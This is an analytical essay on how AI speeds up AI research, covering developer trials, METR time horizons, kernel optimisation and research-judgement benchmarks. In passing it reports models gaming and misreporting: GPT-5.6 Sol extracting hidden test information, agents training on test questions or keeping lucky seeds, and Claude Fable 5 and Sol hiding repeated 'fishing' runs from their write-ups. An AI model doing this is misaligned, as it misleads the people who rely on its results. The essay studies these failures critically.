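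The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the published data to estimate how large the bias could be. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task times by 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. For the developer who benefited most, it was an estimated 25%. TFD calculated that the overall reduction would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the top of the observed range.

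TFD offers that figure as a rough exploration, and it leans towards a large effect within the range of the data. But the missing tasks may lie well outside that range. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Reweighting the submitted tasks cannot recover a tenfold speedup that none of them showed. However, those numbers are the developer's own guess, and the first trial showed that such guesses can be very wrong.

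### Fixed tasks and machine-learning work

METR listed several ways to continue. Shorter, more intensive and better-paid experiments might persuade people to go without AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. However, even more of them might refuse to join, and differences between people would make the result less precise. METR also planned to use questionnaires, and in its 2026 survey it asked separately about the speed of work and its value. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

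Researchers can also give everyone the same task, which prevents participants from withholding tasks but brings back the artificiality that the 2025 trial had avoided. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with research code in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five people tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers, each using an agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4) for half of their assigned papers and working by hand on the other half. Sessions by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent.

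That is probably an underestimate, since five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work after a person had started it. The study timed whole sessions, so a person who did something else while the agent worked would save far more than half of their time. However, the five participants were among the study's authors, and they had no independent way to check whether the reproduced results were correct. Reproducing a paper is also easier to delegate than writing one, because the code usually exists and the goal is clear.

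METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, uses a task closer to the work of an AI company. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that continues the training of an existing model on new examples. The study randomly assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody had to agree to work without an AI model. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

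This design measures only the advantage of one model over another. If Opus 4.6 had doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they were unaided, but the pilot had no unaided group to test that. Its unit of measurement can also exaggerate small differences, because when later hours of work on a script add little, a slightly better result can count as several extra hours of work. The pilot also covers only one task, which has a clear numerical goal, and that favours coding agents.

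Timing a task also misses problems that appear later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot limited to short, generic snippets. They chose the restricted chatbot because a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but knew much less about their own code. When both groups then extended their games without an agent, most of that advantage disappeared, and the agent users did worse once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the initial code. The participants were students using GPT-4.1, an old model, and better agents may reduce the need to understand the code. Still, researchers who can't explain their own experiment code will find it harder to tell a real result from a bug.

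### What carries over to AI companies

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, Anthropic's code output multiple for the last quarter of 2025 corresponds to a coding speedup of 2.5. The speedup in METR's second trial, which was under way that quarter, was 1.04 to 1.22. Selection effects could explain part of the gap, as could low-value or wordy code at Anthropic.

Working conditions at AI companies also differ from those in the trials. Staff can use models before their public release and run many agents at once without paying for them. They write a lot of short-lived experiment code, the kind of new project on which METR expected AI to help most. But the programs that control large training runs look more like the mature open-source projects in the first trial, which have expert maintainers and where mistakes have serious consequences. The trials are therefore better evidence about the reliability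 of self-reports than about how fast people work at Anthropic or OpenAI.

A company could run its own trial, but its staff may be as reluctant as METR's volunteers to give up AI, and the company would lose valuable work if they agreed. An interruption in access to a model can substitute for a trial. On 12 June 2026, an American export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5. Developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, until access returned on 1 July. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment to compare the same developers on different models. Economists had earlier used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to compare having AI with not having it.

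*A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) reports that losing Fable 5 barely changed how much work developers got merged into a project's main code. Five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably raise that amount either. Starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

This result does not necessarily contradict METR's speedup of 1.8, because the two studies measured different things. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so developers lost less when they fell back on it. Some of the work merged during those two and a half weeks must have begun earlier. A count of merged changes also does not reflect their size or difficulty. Most importantly, someone has to review each change before it is merged, and a better model may not make that person any faster.

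Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found such a bottleneck in records from 718 companies. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so the study used those yet to adopt in place of a control group. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the finished software, because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. However, companies chose when to adopt, so the comparison is reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

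AI companies could collect better evidence whenever they release a model internally. Anthropic, for example, plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, so researchers work without the model for a period after it exists. If everyone then switches on the same day, the effect of any other change at the company that month could be mistaken for the effect of the model. Giving randomly chosen teams access a few weeks before the others would solve that problem without asking anyone to give up AI. The company could then compare how many experiments the teams completed and how many of the results held up, which would measure researcher uplift better than the amount of code they merged.

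## Engineering tests and production cases: training code, kernels and infrastructure

Randomised trials take months and need people willing to work without AI. Evaluators avoid both problems by giving an agent an engineering task to complete alone and scoring the result automatically. These tests measure what an agent can do when the task is already clearly defined. Cases from inside AI companies are closer to real AI development, because the agent's code has to work on thousands of chips, but the companies choose which cases to publish.

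### Measuring a time horizon

The best-known of these measures is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled person needs. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, of which there are more than a hundred. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

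probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 67% chance of succeeding on a six-hour task and an 80% chance on a three-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is three hours.

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long people take when they have never seen the task before, so an engineer who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

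Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. The estimate depends on the tasks and the period. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Statisticians have questioned what a doubling of the time horizon means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons rose through the easier range improved less than the chart suggests.

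The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this possible bias remains untested.

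### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed their lengths instead of timing people. If an agent succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon could be almost any length above that of the longest tasks.

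In this range, small choices in the analysis also matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May, just after Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results for publicly available models on work relevant to AI development. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than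 at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Longer tasks delay the point at which agents reach the ceiling, but they are expensive to calibrate. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first developer trial, three attempts at a task of one working month would cost about $72,000, and some of those attempts would fail. If METR estimates the length instead, any error in the estimate carries over to the horizon. Open-ended tasks need expert graders, who are slower than automatic tests and may disagree.

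Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored these attempts. Skill at finding such loopholes is a capability in some sense, but it doesn't show that a model can do the engineering.

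The harshest criticism of time horizons comes from comparing them with ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) made this comparison using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own agents. Extrapolating METR's chart gave the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam's ratios put the corresponding horizon inside the companies at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam compared the same models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal ones.

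Part of this gap may come from how the horizons were compared. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a capability index because METR had not measured those models directly. Real requests can also be vague or impossible, and staff who know the code work faster than METR's newcomers, so horizons based on staff times are shorter. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. A time horizon is therefore better for comparing successive models than for predicting how long an engineer can leave an agent alone.

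### Anthropic's training-code test

With every model release, Anthropic tests how well Claude can speed up AI training. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

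The figure of 4 is what someone achieves in a working day, and a specialist with a month might get much further, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview is 13 times better than a person. Anthropic calls the test a miniature version of a research loop and limits its claim of superhuman performance to optimising steps within a clearly defined experiment. The result therefore does not mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster.

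The starting code explains most of the difference. If a program can run 52 times faster on the same hardware while doing the same arithmetic, it must have been using less than 2% of the hardware's capacity. Large training runs start with much more efficient code. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that the largest Llama 3 model used between 38% and 43% of its chips' theoretical capacity during training. Perfect code could have made that run at most about 2.6 times faster. Any larger gain would have required different calculations or different chips.

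The test may be more informative about small experiments. Engineers rarely spend a week tuning code that will run only a few times. If an agent can make that code several times faster with an hour of work, the same chips can run more experiments. A company with good usage records could check this by comparing the chip hours that similar experiments used before and after agents began tuning the code.

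### How a kernel gain shrinks

Much of the work of speeding up production training is rewriting kernels. Chips do arithmetic far faster than they fetch numbers from memory, so a kernel's speed often depends on how many times it moves data.

Suppose a network has to perform three operations on a billion numbers: add a constant, replace negative values with zero, and multiply by a scaling factor. Each number takes two bytes, so the whole set is 2 gigabytes. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip reads and writes the entire set three times, moving 12 gigabytes. If its memory can transfer 2,000 gigabytes a second, this takes 6 milliseconds. An agent can *fuse* the three kernels into one that reads each number once, does all three operations and writes the result. The chip then moves only 4 gigabytes, which takes 2 milliseconds, a third of the time.

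The best possible time comes from the roofline model, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, use to score kernels:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (data moved ÷ memory speed)

In the example, the arithmetic would take a small fraction of a millisecond, but the data transfer takes 2 milliseconds. The fused kernel has therefore reached the limit set by the data transfer, and no agent could make it faster without changing the task.

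To check correctness, engineers run the old and new kernels on the same random inputs, along with awkward cases such as very large numbers, and compare the outputs. They allow tiny differences because changing the order of operations can change how results are rounded. They then time the new kernel repeatedly on arrays of the sizes that occur in real work. *KernelFoundry* (2026) automates this loop. A language model writes several candidate kernels, and the program compiles, tests and times them, then feeds the results, including failures, back to the model. It also keeps the fastest kernel of each general type so that the search does not settle too early on one approach. According to the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), this kind of repeated refinement has become the standard method, and general coding agents such as Claude Code can do it too.

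Amdahl's law gives the share of training time that a faster kernel saves. If the kernel took up a share f of total training time and is now k times faster, the run saves f × (1 − 1/k) of its time. A kernel that took 5% of the time and became 3 times faster saves 3.3%.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, is the classic production case. In 2025, Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the relevant kernels 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Those figures imply that the kernels accounted for roughly 5% of training time. Google also said the search took days, while experts would have needed weeks.

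A 1% saving is valuable when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it improves by 1% about every three days. Agents would have to find many such savings, or much larger ones, before kernel work alone could noticeably change the trend.

Meta has gone further in making this work routine. Its system *KernelEvolve* (2025) runs continuously in production and writes kernels for language models, recommendation systems and data preparation, on several kinds of chip. The new kernels are 1.25 to 17 times faster than the code they replaced, but calculating the overall saving would require each kernel's share of chip time. Yang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Alibaba, report such shares for the chips that run its finished models. Attention,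 the operation that lets a model relate each word to the others, accounted for 36% of the weighted chip time in their benchmark, while twenty minor operations accounted for about 1% each.

| Kernel | Share of total time | Kernel speedup | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused kernel in the example | 5% | 3 | 3.3% |
| Minor operation | 1% | 17 | 0.9% |
| Attention | 36% | 1.25 | 7.2% |

Given these shares, Meta's smallest speedup would save far more time on attention than its largest would on a minor operation. Engineers have already worked hard to speed up attention because it takes so much of the time, so a further gain there is also better evidence of skill.

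Agents can sometimes write faster kernels than hand-tuned ones. Yang and colleagues built a kernel-writing agent with a library of 298 example files and 244 documents of expert advice. When the agent gets stuck, it passes its best kernel to a fresh copy that can't see some of the earlier attempts, so that the copy tries something different. In a controlled case study, it wrote kernels for two attention operations that were faster than Alibaba's hand-tuned versions. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) transferred its kernels to SGLang and LMDeploy, open-source programs that companies use to run finished models. Submitting the changes to such projects still took some human work, which its developers hoped to automate next.

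### Benchmarks and faulty checks

Agents look less impressive on public kernel benchmarks, mainly because of what the benchmarks compare their kernels with. KernelBench, the first widely used one, has 250 tasks and compares each new kernel with the standard version in PyTorch, the most common software library for building neural networks. An agent can therefore score well by beating code that nobody had optimised. Yang and colleagues' benchmark instead compares each kernel with the roofline limit. It contains 30 operations that Alibaba's systems run, weighted by how much chip time they use.

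In July 2026 results from Yang and colleagues, the best of six frontier coding agents wrote kernels that reached only 10.7% of the hardware limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. The test conditions were unusual because the agents had no web access and some had to write in FlyDSL, a specialised programming language with few public examples. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to missing knowledge of the hardware, not to poor coding. In their case study, giving a strong model the library and search method from their own agent raised its score from 28% to 42% of the limit, which supports this explanation.

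Agents often passed the correctness test by calling the ready-made PyTorch operation instead of writing a new kernel, and they wrote little in the required language. Qwen3.7-Max passed the test 84.8% of the time but used FlyDSL in only 43.8% of cases.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a similar problem in February 2025, after it announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common PyTorch operations. Within days, outside users found that one kernel, reported to be about 150 times faster than the original, was actually slower. The testing program had computed the correct answer first and left it in memory. The new kernel reused that memory, so the test found the correct answer there even though the kernel had not computed it. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the flaw, and it revised its results.

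This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep any kernel that wins through a bug in the test. Comparing every speedup with the roofline limit takes little effort and catches the most suspicious results, those that exceed what the hardware can do. It would not catch a kernel that introduces small numerical errors, which might pass the test and then slowly degrade a model over hundreds of thousands of training steps. A company should therefore also compare full training runs before it adopts a new kernel.

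Post-training tests require more varied engineering. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on a single chip to improve a small base model, which has only been pre-trained. The agent must find or generate training data, choose a method, write the code and decide when to stop. In results from early 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2% across a set of tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions their developers released. On one narrow skill, choosing and calling software functions, an agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the official version of the same model.

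The developers had far more time and compute, but they had to build a general-purpose model, while the agents could concentrate on one test at a time. Some agents took shortcuts by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. Newer models would probably do better, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of what agents can do in December 2026.

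### Crashes, bugs and requests for help

A training run can also lose time when something breaks, and finding the cause can take longer than fixing it. When the debugging option crashed tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to do work that would normally have taken two to three days. Assuming eight-hour workdays, that is a coding speedup of 8 to 12. The company could have saved even more time, since other people's jobs were failing during the search. But this is a single case that Anthropic selected, and the human time is an estimate.

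In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service for outside programmers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is about four fixes per working week, a plausible rate for bugs in unfamiliar code. The thousandfold reduction is stronger evidence than the number of fixes, because it measures a result. Still, the company did not save four years of work, because nobody would have assigned an engineer to this job for that long. The fixes also made the service more reliable, but greater reliability does not by itself make the next model arrive sooner.

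Anthropic also uses Claude to review every proposed change to its code. When it ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Doing well on past changes is easier than being useful in daily work, because a reviewer can catch many known bugs while also raising too many false alarms.

At OpenAI, traffic has fallen in an internal channel where researchers ask for technical help. Each question an agent answers saves time for both the researcher who would have waited and the expert who would have stopped other work to reply. An Anthropic employee similarly says that colleagues used to ask each other for help with scripts and now ask Claude. Unlike a count of lines of code, the drop in traffic doesn't look more impressive when agents write more code than anyone needs. But traffic could also fall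 because staff moved to another channel or the tools became more reliable. A company could rule out these explanations by checking whether similar questions now appear in its agents' records and whether researchers solve their problems sooner.

### Production measurements that would count

A stronger signal would come from measurements of the training runs themselves, such as the share of chip capacity used and the hours lost to failures. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

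Together, these figures limit what better engineering could achieve. If chips run at 40% of their capacity for 90% of the time, the company gets 36% of the theoretical maximum work from them. Raising the first figure to 50% and the second to 95% would increase useful work by 32%. Raising both to 100% would multiply it by 2.8. Experiments run on the same chips, so a company might also be able to run 32% more of them. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, that would make research about 13% faster, without any increase in researcher uplift.

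Neither measurement is enough alone. A program can keep chips busy with unnecessary arithmetic, and a company can avoid failures by saving its progress so often that training slows down. Both problems would show up in the cost of training a fixed model to a fixed score. That cost would also reflect better algorithms, which reduce the arithmetic needed and so are not limited by the ceiling of 2.8. To separate the effect of engineering from falling hardware prices, the company would have to count hours on one type of chip instead of money.

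Agents may not have caused the improvement, because human engineers also make training more efficient. To test this, a company can run a short training job twice on the same chips, once with its current software and once with the agent-written kernels and fixes replaced by earlier human-written versions. This avoids a problem METR had with its volunteers, who could refuse to take part. The agents' contribution to efficiency is the difference in chip hours, minus whatever people would have achieved in the meantime. The company could publish this as a single percentage, as Google did for AlphaEvolve, without revealing how the code works.

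## Tests of experiment design and research judgement

When agents speed up training code, they free chip time. Deciding how to use it takes research judgement, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Suppose a team has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If its engineers can only write the code for 60, a coding agent speeds the team up directly. Once agents can prepare 1,000, progress depends on which 100 the team runs. Anthropic's staff already come up with far more ideas and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

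Good judgement has much the same effect as extra chips. A researcher who learns from 50 experiments what a colleague learns from 100 has in effect doubled the compute available for experiments. Under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, that makes research about 1.4 times faster.

Anthropic argues that AI development could keep accelerating even if models never acquire this skill. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do all of that, each person can direct much more work. But people would still make the choices, so the pace would depend on how well and how quickly they made them. Agents at OpenAI still spend only a small share of their work on planning. That share doesn't show whether they could take over more of it, and the tests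 that bear on this have produced very different results.

### Designing experiments on a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experiment design from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The model receives its score on a practice set but never on the final test.

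The eight tasks are all secret so that no model can train on them. A published example that is not part of the benchmark gives an idea of the difficulty. The researcher has to pick 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts text well in all nine. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. Experiments might test how often to repeat the Zulu pages or how strictly to filter the German ones.

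Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They used the same coding agent and the same budget, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main measure is how efficiently a model uses compute:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the model needed, for the same score

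Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the weaker run's final score. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert took the full 40, the multiplier is 2. If the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, it is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25. A geometric mean combines the multipliers from the runs, so a 2 and a 0.5 average to 1. The multiplier doesn't reflect how far a model surpasses the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human units.

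Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If that advantage carried over to a company's own experiments, Greenblatt's exponent implies that research would be nearly 1.5 times faster than with expert-designed experiments. The comparison is demanding because it sets the average of a model's six runs per task against the best of several people's attempts. The model cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

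The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The way scores rise during a typical run may explain part of the difference. If an expert gets 90% of the way to a final score in 10 hours and spends another 30 hours on the last 10%, a model that finishes at 90% has a multiplier of 0.25, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. A result only 11% better then counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how fast the quality of the research is improving.

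Jaffe and Sherburn also tested what happens when the goal is less clear. In four of the tasks, they withheld the scoring method and the practice set, so the model had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the experts whose scores set the baseline knew how the scoring worked. The model would probably do better in a comparison with experts who didn't know.

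These results bear on whether AI development could become a self-sustaining loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research effort by about 15%. They found an increase of at most 9%, but left out research judgement. On TasteVal, each point now raises the effective compute for experiments by about 15%. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, adding this effect could make the loop self-sustaining, but only if AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself whenever experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research, which uses thousands of chips, as it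 does in research on a single chip.

### Agents that ran a whole project

Anthropic had already given agents a larger problem with a clear score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described a project on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The problem resembles one that people may face when they have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A small model labels examples, with many mistakes, and the agents look for the best way to train a larger model on those labels. In the main experiment, the models had to judge which of two chat responses was better. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

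gap closed = (trained model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best closed 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing.

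The comparison favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a combined 112 hours or so, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adapting published methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could submit unlimited solutions and saw a score each time, so part of the 97% may come from tailoring methods to one dataset. Still, $18,000 is a low cost for a result that far ahead of the known methods.

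People also supplied some of the judgement. They chose the problem, designed the score and gave each agent a different starting direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the true question is when machines can effectively propose their own research directions.

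The agents also looked for ways around the problem. On a mathematics dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, which let them label the data without the weak model. On a coding dataset, they worked out which AI model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. They also tried different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers for a training run, and kept the luckiest results. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues therefore used the chat data, which was harder to game, for the main result.

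The best method also worked on the mathematics and coding data, although another promising one failed on code. A method that had closed 78% of the gap improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise, when the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. They suspect they applied it too crudely, and they tried it only once. But a method would have to produce a gain at this step before the research could speed up a company's next model.

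### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test of originality. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip hours to invent a post-training technique that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong, recent human-developed method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

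Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also slowed training, and at equal training time the gain was 15%. Most of the gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

The models' own accounts were more flattering. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs, and Fable 5 wrote in its log that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Because results vary by chance, repeating runs and keeping the best one can make a useless method look effective. If the method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above its average. A company that delegated research to these agents would have to check every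 claimed gain, which would use up some of the time the agents had saved.

Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Part of the difficulty is therefore in making a new idea work, in addition to coming up with it.

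Epoch used only one method for comparison, and that method had already succeeded. Many human teams would also fail to match it if they started from nothing with 3,000 chip hours. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected its result.

TasteVal offers a partial human comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. None of these, and none of the experts' solutions, contained a component new to the literature. Of the experts' solutions, 72% combined known techniques and another 20% only tuned one. Unlike Epoch's task, then, matching experts in 40 chip hours doesn't require invention.

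A newer benchmark from the company Scale AI is broader. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results on 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks. These scores don't show how the models compare with people, who would not get a perfect score either. On tasks scored by a model's error at predicting text, a perfect score is impossible because nobody can predict every next word.

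### Research questions without a score

Much research starts without any measure of success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference, with $3,000 for model use and separate credits for chips. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

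Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They called the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the conclusions unsupported and the writing hard to follow. The agents had nevertheless done the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help only with a bug in the software that ran them. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

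The agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and argued from those failures that no such method could work. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws in the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but never started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

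The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have judged different approaches more harshly. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the AI reviewers found many of the same flaws, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. That agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly.

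### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller judgement, what a researcher should do next. It found 129 moments in its staff's Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

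The test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of being better. The figures therefore don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

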